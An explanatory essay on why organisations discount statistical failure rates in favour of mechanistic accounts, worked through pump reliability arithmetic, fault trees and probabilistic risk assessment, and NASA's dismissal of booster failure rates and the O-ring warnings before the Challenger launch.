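# Why Statistical Predictions of Risk Are Often Taken Less Seriously than Mechanistic Explanations of Failure

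## What counts as a statistical prediction and what as a mechanistic explanation

People who run dangerous equipment learn about its weaknesses mainly in two ways. They can count how often similar equipment has failed and expect a similar rate in future. This gives a statistical prediction, which is a probability of failure that doesn't specify how a particular machine would fail. They can also inspect a machine, find out what is going wrong inside it, and work out where that will lead. This gives a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the steps by which that machine would fail, each causing the next. The claim at issue is that organisations often act on mechanistic explanations and set statistical predictions aside, even when both concern the same danger.

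An invented case shows the difference. A chemical works has 100 pumps of one type, and long maintenance records show that one in 50 such pumps fails each year, so each pump has a 2% chance of failing in the coming year. Then a technician notices that the bearing on pump 14 is overheating and traces the heat to a blocked oil line. Without oil, the metal surfaces rub, friction heats them further, the bearing seizes and the shaft stops turning.

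The 2% figure is a measure of how often pumps fail, not of which pumps will fail, in which month or from what cause. The blocked line explains how the bearing would fail, but the explanation includes no number, so the technician still cannot tell whether the bearing will last the afternoon or the rest of the year.

The 2% is a forecast, though it is easy to treat as background because it isn't specific to pump 14. A pump with a 98% chance of surviving each year has a 0.98^10, or 82%, chance of surviving ten years, and so about an 18% chance of failing within the decade. A manager can order spares on that basis without knowing why any pump will fail. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, gives the formula engineers normally use, P = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per unit of time and t is the time. A rate of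 0.02 a year over ten years again gives about 18%. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which means that parts do not wear out and early testing has removed the defective ones. Old pumps with worn bearings would break that assumption, so even this simple forecast depends partly on a belief about how pumps fail.

The 2% is a base rate, the share of cases in a group that have a given outcome. The group here, all pumps of this type, is the reference class. A different class will usually give a different rate. Pump 14 also belongs to the class of pumps in hot rooms and the class of pumps more than eight years old, and each has its own rate. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the stock example of someone who wants to know his chance of living to 80 and who is male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname.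 Critics of statistical predictions emphasize this dependence on the choice of class.

Safety engineers decide which data to use for a component by ranking the sources. Stamatelatos and colleagues put records of the component itself on actual missions first, then mission records of a component of similar design, then life tests, and so on down to standard reliability handbooks, which come seventh and last. They add that uncertainty about which figures apply to the component can be much larger than the statistical error in any one figure.

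### Two things called "probability"

People use the word "probability" for both measured frequencies and expert judgements. On the simplest frequency interpretation, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of actual cases in the reference class that had it. The 2% is such a proportion, and anyone with access to the maintenance log can check it. This interpretation works poorly for events that happen only once, because a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, who based his theory of probability on frequencies, accepted this limitation and held that a "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person.

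On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a suitably rational person is that something will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the classic way to measure it, which is to ask for the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. An engineer who puts the chance that pump 14 seizes this month at 70% is reporting a degree of belief. The 70% isn't recorded in any log, and a colleague who has seen the same bearing might say 40% without breaking any rule of the probability calculus. The 70% is a statistical prediction only if it is based on a count of similar cases, and a manager who hears only the number can't tell whether it is.

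Risk analysts often need both meanings at once. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which sets out a method for NASA, uses a scheme called "probability of frequency". The analyst imagines many thousands of shuttle launches and asks in what fraction the vehicle would be lost. That fraction is a frequency, but nobody knows its value because nobody can run the experiment. The analyst can instead report a curve showing how much confidence the evidence supports in each possible value. For example, an analyst might be 99% confident that the frequency of losing the vehicle is no higher than one in 100.

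The same distinction matters at the chemical works. One failure in 50 pump-years (a pump-year is one pump running for one year) and 20 failures in 1,000 pump-years both give a failure rate of 2% a year. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11% in the first case and from about 1.2% to 3.1% in the second. A manager who is told only "2%" can't tell which of these records the figure is based on.

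### How engineers join causes to numbers

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each component's failure modes, or the ways it can fail, and records what each would do to the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure mode from the mechanism that produces it and the effect that follows, and they show that the labels depend on which part of the system the analyst is studying. "Valve unable to open" is a failure mode to someone studying the valve, a mechanism to someone studying the fuel system around it, and an effect to someone studying the actuator that should have moved it. Likewise, a seized bearing explains why pump 14 stopped, but the blocked oil line explains why the bearing seized, and something must have blocked the line. A mechanistic explanation always stops at some level, usually one where somebody can intervene.

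An FMEA can also include numbers. The NASA manual gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In past experience with this type of amplifier, 90% of failures were open circuits, which the other amplifier can cover, and 5% were short circuits, which bring the system down. The remaining 5% were spread across 28 rarer modes, all of which the analysts cautiously treat as fatal to the system. If every amplifier failure were fatal, the risk to the system would be about 2 in 1,000. Counting only the short circuits and rarer modes lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000. This tenfold difference comes entirely from knowing how amplifiers fail. However, an FMEA considers faults one at a time, so it misses accidents that require two faults together.

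A fault tree covers combinations. The technique has been a standard one since at least the time of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published and which NASA later updated. The analyst begins with one unwanted event, such as the loss of cooling water, and steps backwards through its immediate causes, then through theirs, until reaching events for which failure data exist. Gates join the events. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For two events A and B the arithmetic is:

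- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). The output of the AND gate then has probability P(A) × P(B), and the output of the OR gate has probability P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

Suppose that a pump stops if its bearing seizes or its motor burns out, and that each has an independent 1% chance of happening in a year. The OR gate gives 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or 1.99%, which is so close to 2% that engineers usually just add small probabilities. Suppose also that the works loses its cooling only if pumps 14 and 15 both fail in the same year. If they fail independently, the AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.02, or one chance in 2,500. But if anything that stops pump 14 also stops pump 15, for example because the same oil line feeds both,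 the probability of losing both is 2%, fifty times higher than if they failed independently.

Errors this large are not limited to the invented pumps. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA workshop presentation, takes two valves that each fail one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. Boyer then assumes a 4.7% chance that when one valve fails, a shared cause, such as a design or maintenance error, also disables the other. This raises the joint figure to 48 in a million. With three valves, the independent calculation gives one in a billion, while the simplest model of shared causes puts the true risk about 47,000 times higher, and a finer model roughly halves that. Stamatelatos and colleagues call answers of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" because, in their experience, such an answer generally means that the analyst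 has missed a likelier way for the system to fail. A fault tree contains only the faults its makers thought realistic, so it can miss failures that a count of past failures would include even if nobody understood them.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines these pieces. In Boyer's summary, analysts use it to work out what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst starts from an initiating event and follows the possible sequences, giving each step a probability conditional on the steps before it. At the works, the oil line might block in 1% of years. The temperature alarm might then fail one time in ten, and an operator on his rounds might miss the silent alarm half the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, so this sequence would lead to a seized bearing in one year in 2,000. If a step has no usable record, the analyst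 uses a fault tree to break it into smaller events that do. A PRA of the space shuttle can contain tens of thousands of such sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

This work makes sense when the whole system has too little history. In Boyer's example, if NASA had run 1,000 space stations for 50 years each and lost 60, it would not need a PRA to find the rate of loss. With one station, about ten years of operation and no losses, it has to estimate the rate from the records of the parts and a model of how their failures could lead to the loss of the station.

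Statistical and mechanistic warnings are two ends of a range, with a bare count of failed pumps at one end and a blocked oil line with no number attached at the other. An FMEA with percentages, a quantified fault tree and a PRA fall between them, because each takes its structure from a causal account and many of its numbers from base rates. A warning can also move along the range as experience builds up. If 40 oil lines had blocked at the works, and the bearing had seized within a week in 30 of those cases, the technician's explanation would come with a base rate of 75%.

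### The claim and three views of it

The claim that organisations discount statistical predictions applies most clearly to warnings that are almost purely statistical or almost purely mechanistic, where a manager has only a failure rate or only an explanation of how the failure would happen. The best-known test of the claim is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which went ahead despite warnings of both kinds.

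Some hold that giving statistical predictions less weight than mechanistic explanations is an error of judgement, because people respond to a causal story and neglect a frequency that should matter to them at least as much. Others hold that it is often justified, because a mechanism describes the machine in question, while a frequency describes a group that may not resemble it. A third view attributes the difference to the organisation's rules and habits rather than to individual minds. On this view, those rules and habits determine which evidence counts and which side bears the burden of proof, and so loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

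These views partly concern different questions, because the claim has two parts. The first is about what people do, which experiments and records of real decisions can settle. The second is about what they ought to do, which depends on how well each kind of warning predicts and how much harm a mistake does. Evidence that managers prefer mechanisms does not show that they are wrong to. If the manager of the works has one mechanic free for one day, he is right to put the mechanism ahead of the frequency and send her to clear the oil line on pump 14. But if he then cancels his order for spare pumps because nobody has found a fault in the other 99, he overlooks that, at a failure rate of 2% a year, he should still expect about two of them to fail within twelve months.

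## The failure rates NASA set aside before Challenger

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that help lift a shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. Federal safety experts had been studying how often such boosters fail since at least 1983, and their estimate of the failure rate was a hundred times higher than NASA's. NASA's managers had distrusted estimates of this kind since the Apollo programme of the 1960s, and they did not accept this one.

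### The Apollo estimate

During Apollo, NASA analysts put the chance of success below 5%. Harry Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the agency's administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the analysis. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that engineers reduce risk through their attention to design.

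The estimate was far too pessimistic. A fire on the launch pad killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13's way to the Moon, but NASA lost no Apollo crew in space. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the error to analysts who allowed for uncertainty by giving each subsystem a deliberately high risk of failure and then combined the high figures. Suppose a mission needs 100 subsystems to work, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of failing. The chance of success is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If a cautious analyst enters 3% for each subsystem instead, the calculated chance of success falls to 0.97^100, which is less than 5%.

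The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) reports a less dramatic account from NASA staff, who said only that NASA had decided early in Apollo not to use numerical probabilities in its decisions. The Council's committee thought the reason was a shortage of failure data. Scarce data is a poor reason to abandon probabilistic risk assessment, which is meant for systems with little history.

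NASA was right to distrust the Apollo figure, but it was not consistently skeptical. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a few years later, people at the agency were casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, with little justification, to express their confidence in a mission or subsystem.

NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis for the shuttle. Parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission went on a Critical Items List, which had 2,369 entries before Challenger. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could kill the crew. The rating measured only how bad the failure would be, so a part that almost never failed could rank above a pair of backup parts that often failed together. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and other NASA risk analysts, acknowledges that these qualitative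 methods made the risks hard to rank and impossible to add up. NASA therefore had no sound way to work out from its list of failure mechanisms how often a shuttle would be lost.

### The estimates for the plutonium missions

NASA planned to use the shuttle to launch spacecraft that carried plutonium, including the Galileo probe, and a launch accident could have scattered the plutonium. The White House had to approve each of these launches and used estimates of the odds of an accident to decide, which forced NASA to address the risk in numbers.

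In the earliest of the studies that Jones describes, analysts found that the boosters posed the greatest risk and that rockets of this kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40. Citing "engineering judgment", NASA replaced that rate with an assumed risk of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected to the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and thought the risk was about 1 in 100, based on the boosters' track record. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own safety analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

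The lowest figure came from expert opinion rather than a fault tree or flight records. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that NASA required its analysts to supplement the limited flight data with the opinions of its own experts, who put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. With that input, early studies estimated the risk of losing the whole shuttle at one flight in several thousand. Although the booster figure was a degree of belief, readers of those studies would have seen what looked like a calculated probability.

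The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, whose members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, assessed such launches for the White House. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, three professional risk analysts used the failure rates from 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches, and the panel estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. NASA's figure was 1 in 100,000, and panel members raised the difference with the agency several times. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member, later testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" that far. The two sides were apparently still arguing when Challenger launched.

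Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, wanted a failure rate because he had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges, so that controllers on the ground could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the presidential commission's report on the accident, gives Ullian's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25.

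That count includes the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding their mistakes. For mature rockets, Feynman suggested a rate of 1 in 50. He thought that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable with the technology of the day. Because the shuttle had two boosters, he doubled these rates to get the risk per flight. By his figures, even the review panel had underestimated the risk.

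In a lecture about his time on the commission, Feynman (1987) recalls the argument over the charges. Ullian estimated the danger at about 1 in 100, which was high enough to justify them. Senior NASA officials put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000 and told him to leave the charges off because the shuttle was so safe that it would never fall on a city.

These analysts used different sets of launches and made different allowances, so their rates vary widely, as one would expect from the reference class problem. But Ullian's count, the 1 in 40, the Air Force figure and the panel's estimate are all at least a hundred times higher than 1 in 100,000.

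### Why NASA preferred engineering judgement

Feynman quotes NASA's case for setting the failure rates aside from a safety document that Johnson Space Center issued for the plutonium missions in February 1985. NASA pointed out that the rates came from unmanned rockets, but the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." It added that the very high success rate of crewed flights had led to a difference in philosophy, with unmanned programmes using numerical probabilities and crewed programmes using engineering judgement.

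Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, defended this position before two House subcommittees on 4 March 1986, five weeks after the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argued that the panel's calculations did not account for advances in rocket design or the safety margins built into crewed rockets. He said NASA had tried similar estimates for Apollo, and the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study." The agency instead used engineering judgement to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses, and he said it had built the boosters to that level.

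Part of this is a fair objection about reference classes. A rocket designed and inspected for a human crew may well fail less often than an old missile, so a rate that combines the two would overstate the crewed rocket's risk. But Feynman's allowances for maturity and special care lower Ullian's rate only about fourfold. To get from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000, crewed rockets would have to be 4,000 times safer than the rockets in the count. Neither the 1985 document, as Feynman quotes it, nor Silveira's reported testimony contains evidence of an improvement that large.

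Silveira's comparison with Apollo was also weaker than it sounded. The Apollo figure was too pessimistic because analysts had combined cautious guesses about many subsystems. The booster failure rates came from counting how many whole rockets had failed in flight, so cautious guesses could not have inflated them. A "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 is a target that engineers can miss.

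NASA set aside the failure counts because it was confident in the care its engineers took. It did not describe how a booster was likely to fail and show that the shuttle's boosters had no such weakness, so its reasons had little to do with preferring one account of failure to another. Its confidence was also a causal belief, but one about why things go right, which is much harder to check than whether an oil line is blocked.

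### Feynman's replies

Feynman pointed out that at the claimed risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also asked whether NASA's phrase "very close to 1.0" meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He then pointed out that NASA officials declined to use Ullian's method of estimating reliability from past flights, but relied on past flights to justify that decision. Their justification began with the word "Historically" and cited the success of earlier crewed missions. If that record counted as evidence, they should have been willing to count the failures and near failures as well.

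He next argued that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see nothing but perfect flights and would need an enormous number of them to establish the figure. If the risk were much higher, problems, near failures and perhaps an actual failure would appear within a reasonable number of flights, and standard statistical methods could estimate the risk. NASA had already had problems and near accidents, including damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints.

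Feynman also asked why, if engineering judgement was the better guide, the engineers' judgement was so far from the managers'. Across the shuttle programme he met estimates of losing the vehicle and crew that ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. For the three liquid-fuel main engines, he collected the following estimates of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
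|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

In his lecture, Feynman describes a meeting at Marshall where he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA determined reliability. When Feynman pressed him for the result, he said 100%, then 100% minus a small amount, and finally gave the small amount as 1 in 100,000.

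Four slips of paper are a small sample, and Feynman collected them after the accident, when engineers had good reason to sound worried. Job alone also does not explain the estimates in the table, since the manufacturer's engineers were much closer to NASA's managers than to the engineers at Marshall. But the estimates do show that NASA had no single "engineering judgement" to set against the statistics, because its own engineers' judgement had put the risk much closer to the rocket counts than to the official figure.

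Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' test record. In about 250,000 seconds of running, they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 in the first half and three in the second. The engineers were evidently fixing problems, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 missions for one engine, and the chance of a surprise is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Having three engines would raise the risk to a flight, while the shuttle's ability to abort on two would lower it. He concluded that unknown problems alone made the risk at least 1 in 500, and that the known problems NASA had not solved would add to it. The method is crude, but it allows for improvement, which Silveira accused the panel's analysts of leaving out.

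### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last mission, and Feynman found that officials often accepted earlier success as an argument for taking the same risk again. We can check how much those flights supported NASA's figure by calculating the chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If each flight carries the same risk p and the flights are independent, that chance is (1 − p)^24.

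| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |

Even at a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, a perfect record over 24 flights was the most likely result, with a probability of about 62%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the probability was 99.98%, only about 1.6 times as high. A manager who had thought the two risk figures equally likely before the first flight should therefore have given the lower one a probability of about 62% after the 24th. If he had looked at the rocket counts and thought 1 in 50 was 100 times as likely as 1 in 100,000, he should still have thought it about 62 times as likely after the 24 flights.

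The 24 safe flights also give an upper limit on the risk. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which that many safe flights in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per launch. The record was therefore compatible with losing roughly one shuttle in every nine launches. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row, or one a day for some 820 years.

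Losses are much more informative than successes. The loss of the 25th flight was 2,000 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 50 than if it was 1 in 100,000. Including the 24 earlier successes reduces that ratio to about 1,200 to 1.

NASA could have learned more about the risk before losing a shuttle by studying what happened during the flights as well as counting safe returns. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis in which Kaplan applied Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as evidence comes in, to the near misses before Challenger. He showed that these near misses could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

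### NASA's return to probability

The presidential commission recommended an outside audit of NASA's methods, and the National Research Council reported in January 1988. It found that NASA's reluctance to use numerical probability "still prevails today". NASA's reviews contained numbers throughout, but these were mostly raw data that people used qualitatively. The agency did not routinely run even simple trend analyses, and it employed too few people with statistical training to change that.

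The committee thought that the Apollo decision had reinforced itself. Because NASA did not use probabilities, it had not hired statisticians or built up a database of failures, and without them nobody could easily produce a useful probability. Such data would also have helped designers understand how parts fail, which was the kind of evidence NASA preferred.

The committee recommended that NASA apply PRA to the shuttle as soon as possible. It thought that the numbers should help "ensure that system weaknesses and problems 'bubble up'" to decision-makers, but should not replace sound technical judgement. NASA had started some small trials and planned to judge PRA by comparing its results with those of the existing analyses. The committee warned that this was the wrong test, because a PRA that found no new problems could still be valuable if it would have improved the original decisions to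 fly with known ones.

Resistance continued into the early 1990s. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that some people at NASA would rather have spent the money on strengthening the shuttle, which assumed they already knew which parts to strengthen. Others thought Bayesian probabilities were too subjective. Two trial studies, one of the auxiliary power units and one of the main propulsion pressurisation system, eased some of these doubts. The analysts found that a small number of critical items accounted for most of the risk, and they identified several important ways the systems could fail that earlier qualitative work had missed.

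NASA had changed its official estimate by the time flights resumed in September 1988, when officials put the risk of catastrophe at 1 flight in 50, according to The New York Times (2005). A probabilistic risk assessment for the Galileo launch, covering only the ascent, gave a median of 1 in 78, and a 1995 study that attempted to cover the whole mission gave a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. By 1998 the estimate had fallen to 1 in 234 in a limited assessment, which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compare with later calculations in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

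In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam from the external fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. The next full assessments put the risk much higher than the 1998 figure. Hamlin and colleagues give 1 in 67 for a version presented in 2006 and 1 in 85 for the 2009 version, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They attribute most of the difference between these two estimates to safety improvements after Columbia.

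NASA analysts also used the finished model to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme, drawing on what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger, but that it had fallen by almost a factor of ten by the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce Hamlin's estimates as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights that followed. A press report reposted on collectSPACE, a space history site, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, including Challenger's last. At the press report's odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, which raises some doubt about the retrospective figures, although they fall within the 12% bound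 from the flight record.

Jones argues that the Apollo-era decision to stop risk analysis was the fundamental cause of the shuttle accidents, because it allowed NASA to accept a dangerous design without knowing the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have shown just before the Challenger flight by removing from the modern model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They found that it would have understated the risk about fivefold. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the analysts would have reported about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the figure managers were using.

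A count of past rockets is less prone to this error, because it includes failures that nobody foresaw. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross, of Johnson Space Center, and Vesely, who had retired from NASA, observe that new launch vehicles have failed far more often on their early flights than PRA predicted. Analysts tend to model a mature vehicle whose early faults are already gone. Cross and Vesely therefore turned to the historical record of launches, as Ullian had done, to estimate the risk of a first flight.

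The shuttle made its last flight in 2011, after 133 successful missions and two losses, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 5% per flight, which includes the 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 that Feynman discussed but excludes 1 in 100,000. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Only Challenger's loss began with a booster. The chance of at least one booster failure over the whole programme was about 1 in 8 at the review panel's rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight, and about 1 in 740 at NASA's own 1 in 100,000.

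## The O-ring warning on the eve of the launch

NASA's managers had objected that the booster failure rates came from other rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's own boosters, explained to some of those managers how cold could keep a booster joint from sealing and advised against launching the next morning. By about 11 p.m., a little over two hours into the discussion, Thiokol's managers had overruled them.

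### How cold could open the joint

Thiokol made each booster in cylindrical segments, which workers stacked and joined at the launch site. At each "field joint", the rim of the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped slot in the lower one (the clevis), and 177 steel pins held the two together. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to seal it, with putty to protect them from the heat.

The design used pressure from the burning gas to seal the joint. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to drive the putty outwards. This would compress the air in front of the primary O-ring and force the ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring did not seal, the pressure was supposed to push the secondary ring into place in the same way.

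But the pressure also widened the gap. The booster's walls bulged outwards more than the stiffer joint did, so the tang and clevis rotated away from each other. Assembling the joint had squeezed each O-ring by roughly 0.04 inches, and the rubber had to spring back fast enough to stay in contact with both metal surfaces.

Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In early 1985 Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol engineer, squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates 0.03 inches apart, slightly more slowly than the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. The joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds. Thompson's test had no hot gas pushing the ring into place, which may be why real joints had sealed at temperatures where his test ring did not.

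If the primary ring was slow to seal, hot gas would pass it, which engineers called blow-by. Whether the secondary ring could then stop the gas depended on how far the gap had already opened. Roger Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, reproduces the timetable that he and his fellow engineers at Thiokol had shown NASA headquarters in August 1985:

| Time after ignition | Thiokol's assessment of the secondary O-ring |
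|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 seconds | High probability of a reliable seal |
| 0.17 to 0.33 seconds | Reduced probability of a reliable seal |
| 0.33 to 0.6 seconds | High probability of no seal |
| 0.6 seconds to 2 minutes | High probability of no seal if erosion penetrates the primary ring |

Cold threatened both O-rings. A stiff primary ring would take longer to seal, and if it failed after a third of a second, the secondary ring would probably have lifted off the metal it was meant to seal against.

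Boisjoly had put much of this in writing six months earlier. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* include his July 1985 memo to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. On a recent flight, the primary ring in one booster's nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", because the secondary ring could not keep up as the gap opened. He warned that the result could be "loss of human life".

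The accident largely followed this account. Black smoke puffed from a joint in the right booster within a second of launch, and a small, steady flame appeared near the end of the first minute. The flame breached the external fuel tank. The Presidential Commission concluded that the seals in the joint between the booster's two lowest segments had failed.

### What the engineers told NASA

Thiokol's engineers learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They had less than an hour to prepare charts for a conference call between Thiokol in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F at 9 a.m. the next day and 38°F at 2 p.m. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

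That flight, in January 1985, was their main evidence. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters afterwards and found that hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints. The grease behind the rings was jet black along an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. He told NASA that a colder ring would be harder, the grease around it would be thicker, and the ring would take longer to seal. He compared this to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

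Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation to launch only when the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

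### The request for a number

NASA participants asked Boisjoly several times during the presentation to quantify his concerns. He told the Presidential Commission he had answered, "I couldn't quantify it. I had no data to quantify it." He could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. When they asked again for data, he said he had been trying to get more measurements of the rubber's resilience since October.

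His reply suggests he did not take this as a request for the probability of losing the shuttle. The numbers he lacked were about the mechanism, such as how much longer a ring at 29°F would take to seal in a real joint and how cold the ring could get before it sealed too late. Without them, he could explain why cold made the joint more dangerous but could not show that 29°F was too cold.

Someone on the call then pointed out that gas had also leaked past the O-rings on a flight in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. This made it harder to blame the cold. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more. The soot on the warm flight was light grey and covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees.

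The warm flight showed that blow-by could happen without cold, but cold could still have made a difference. The flight should also have worried NASA because it meant that the primary rings could leak at ordinary temperatures. But the engineers' evidence for a trend was thin, because they had only two flights to compare and judged how bad each leak was mainly by the amount of soot.

The 53°F limit was also open to criticism, because the mechanism gave no reason to expect the joint to be safe at 53°F but unsafe at 52°F. Lund's engineers had chosen the figure because it was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Their charts also included four test motors that had fired with O-rings at 47 to 52°F and no blow-by. The engineers attributed those results to technicians who had repaired holes in the putty before the tests.

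Mulloy asked whether it was "truly logical" that the system had to be at 53°F to fly, and recalled saying that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but he could not understand why it would accept a launch below 40°F. He believed 40°F was the lowest temperature anyone claimed the motor was qualified for.

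### Why the managers thought the joint would hold

After Mulloy explained why he found the data inconclusive, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk with his colleagues off the line, but they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's general manager, said they would have to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they felt that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior managers agreed to recommend a launch.

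The managers' reasons were largely mechanistic too. In the written rationale he read to NASA, Kilminster accepted that the O-rings would be about 20°F colder than on the January 1985 flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seal, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. But he disagreed with the engineers about what would happen next, writing that gas pressure would reach the secondary ring before the metal parts rotated, and that this ring would seal. The leak check before launch helped because it had already pushed the secondary ring to the side of its groove where it needed to be.

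Much of the dispute therefore came down to whether the gas would reach the secondary ring before the gap opened too far for the ring to seal, a matter of a few tenths of a second. The engineers agreed that the secondary ring would probably still work if the leak came early, but they feared that cold would delay the leak past that point. Neither side had measured the timing in a full-scale joint at 29°F.

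Mulloy cited tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had held cold gas. When the commission asked whether the tests had used an actual joint, he said they had used a full-size ring and groove in a scaled test device. Boisjoly objects that the device was a solid block of metal that could not bend as the joint did, so the tests could not show whether a cold ring would keep the gap sealed as it widened. The managers' confidence in the secondary ring also contradicted NASA's own paperwork, which since December 1982 had classified the joint as having no backup.

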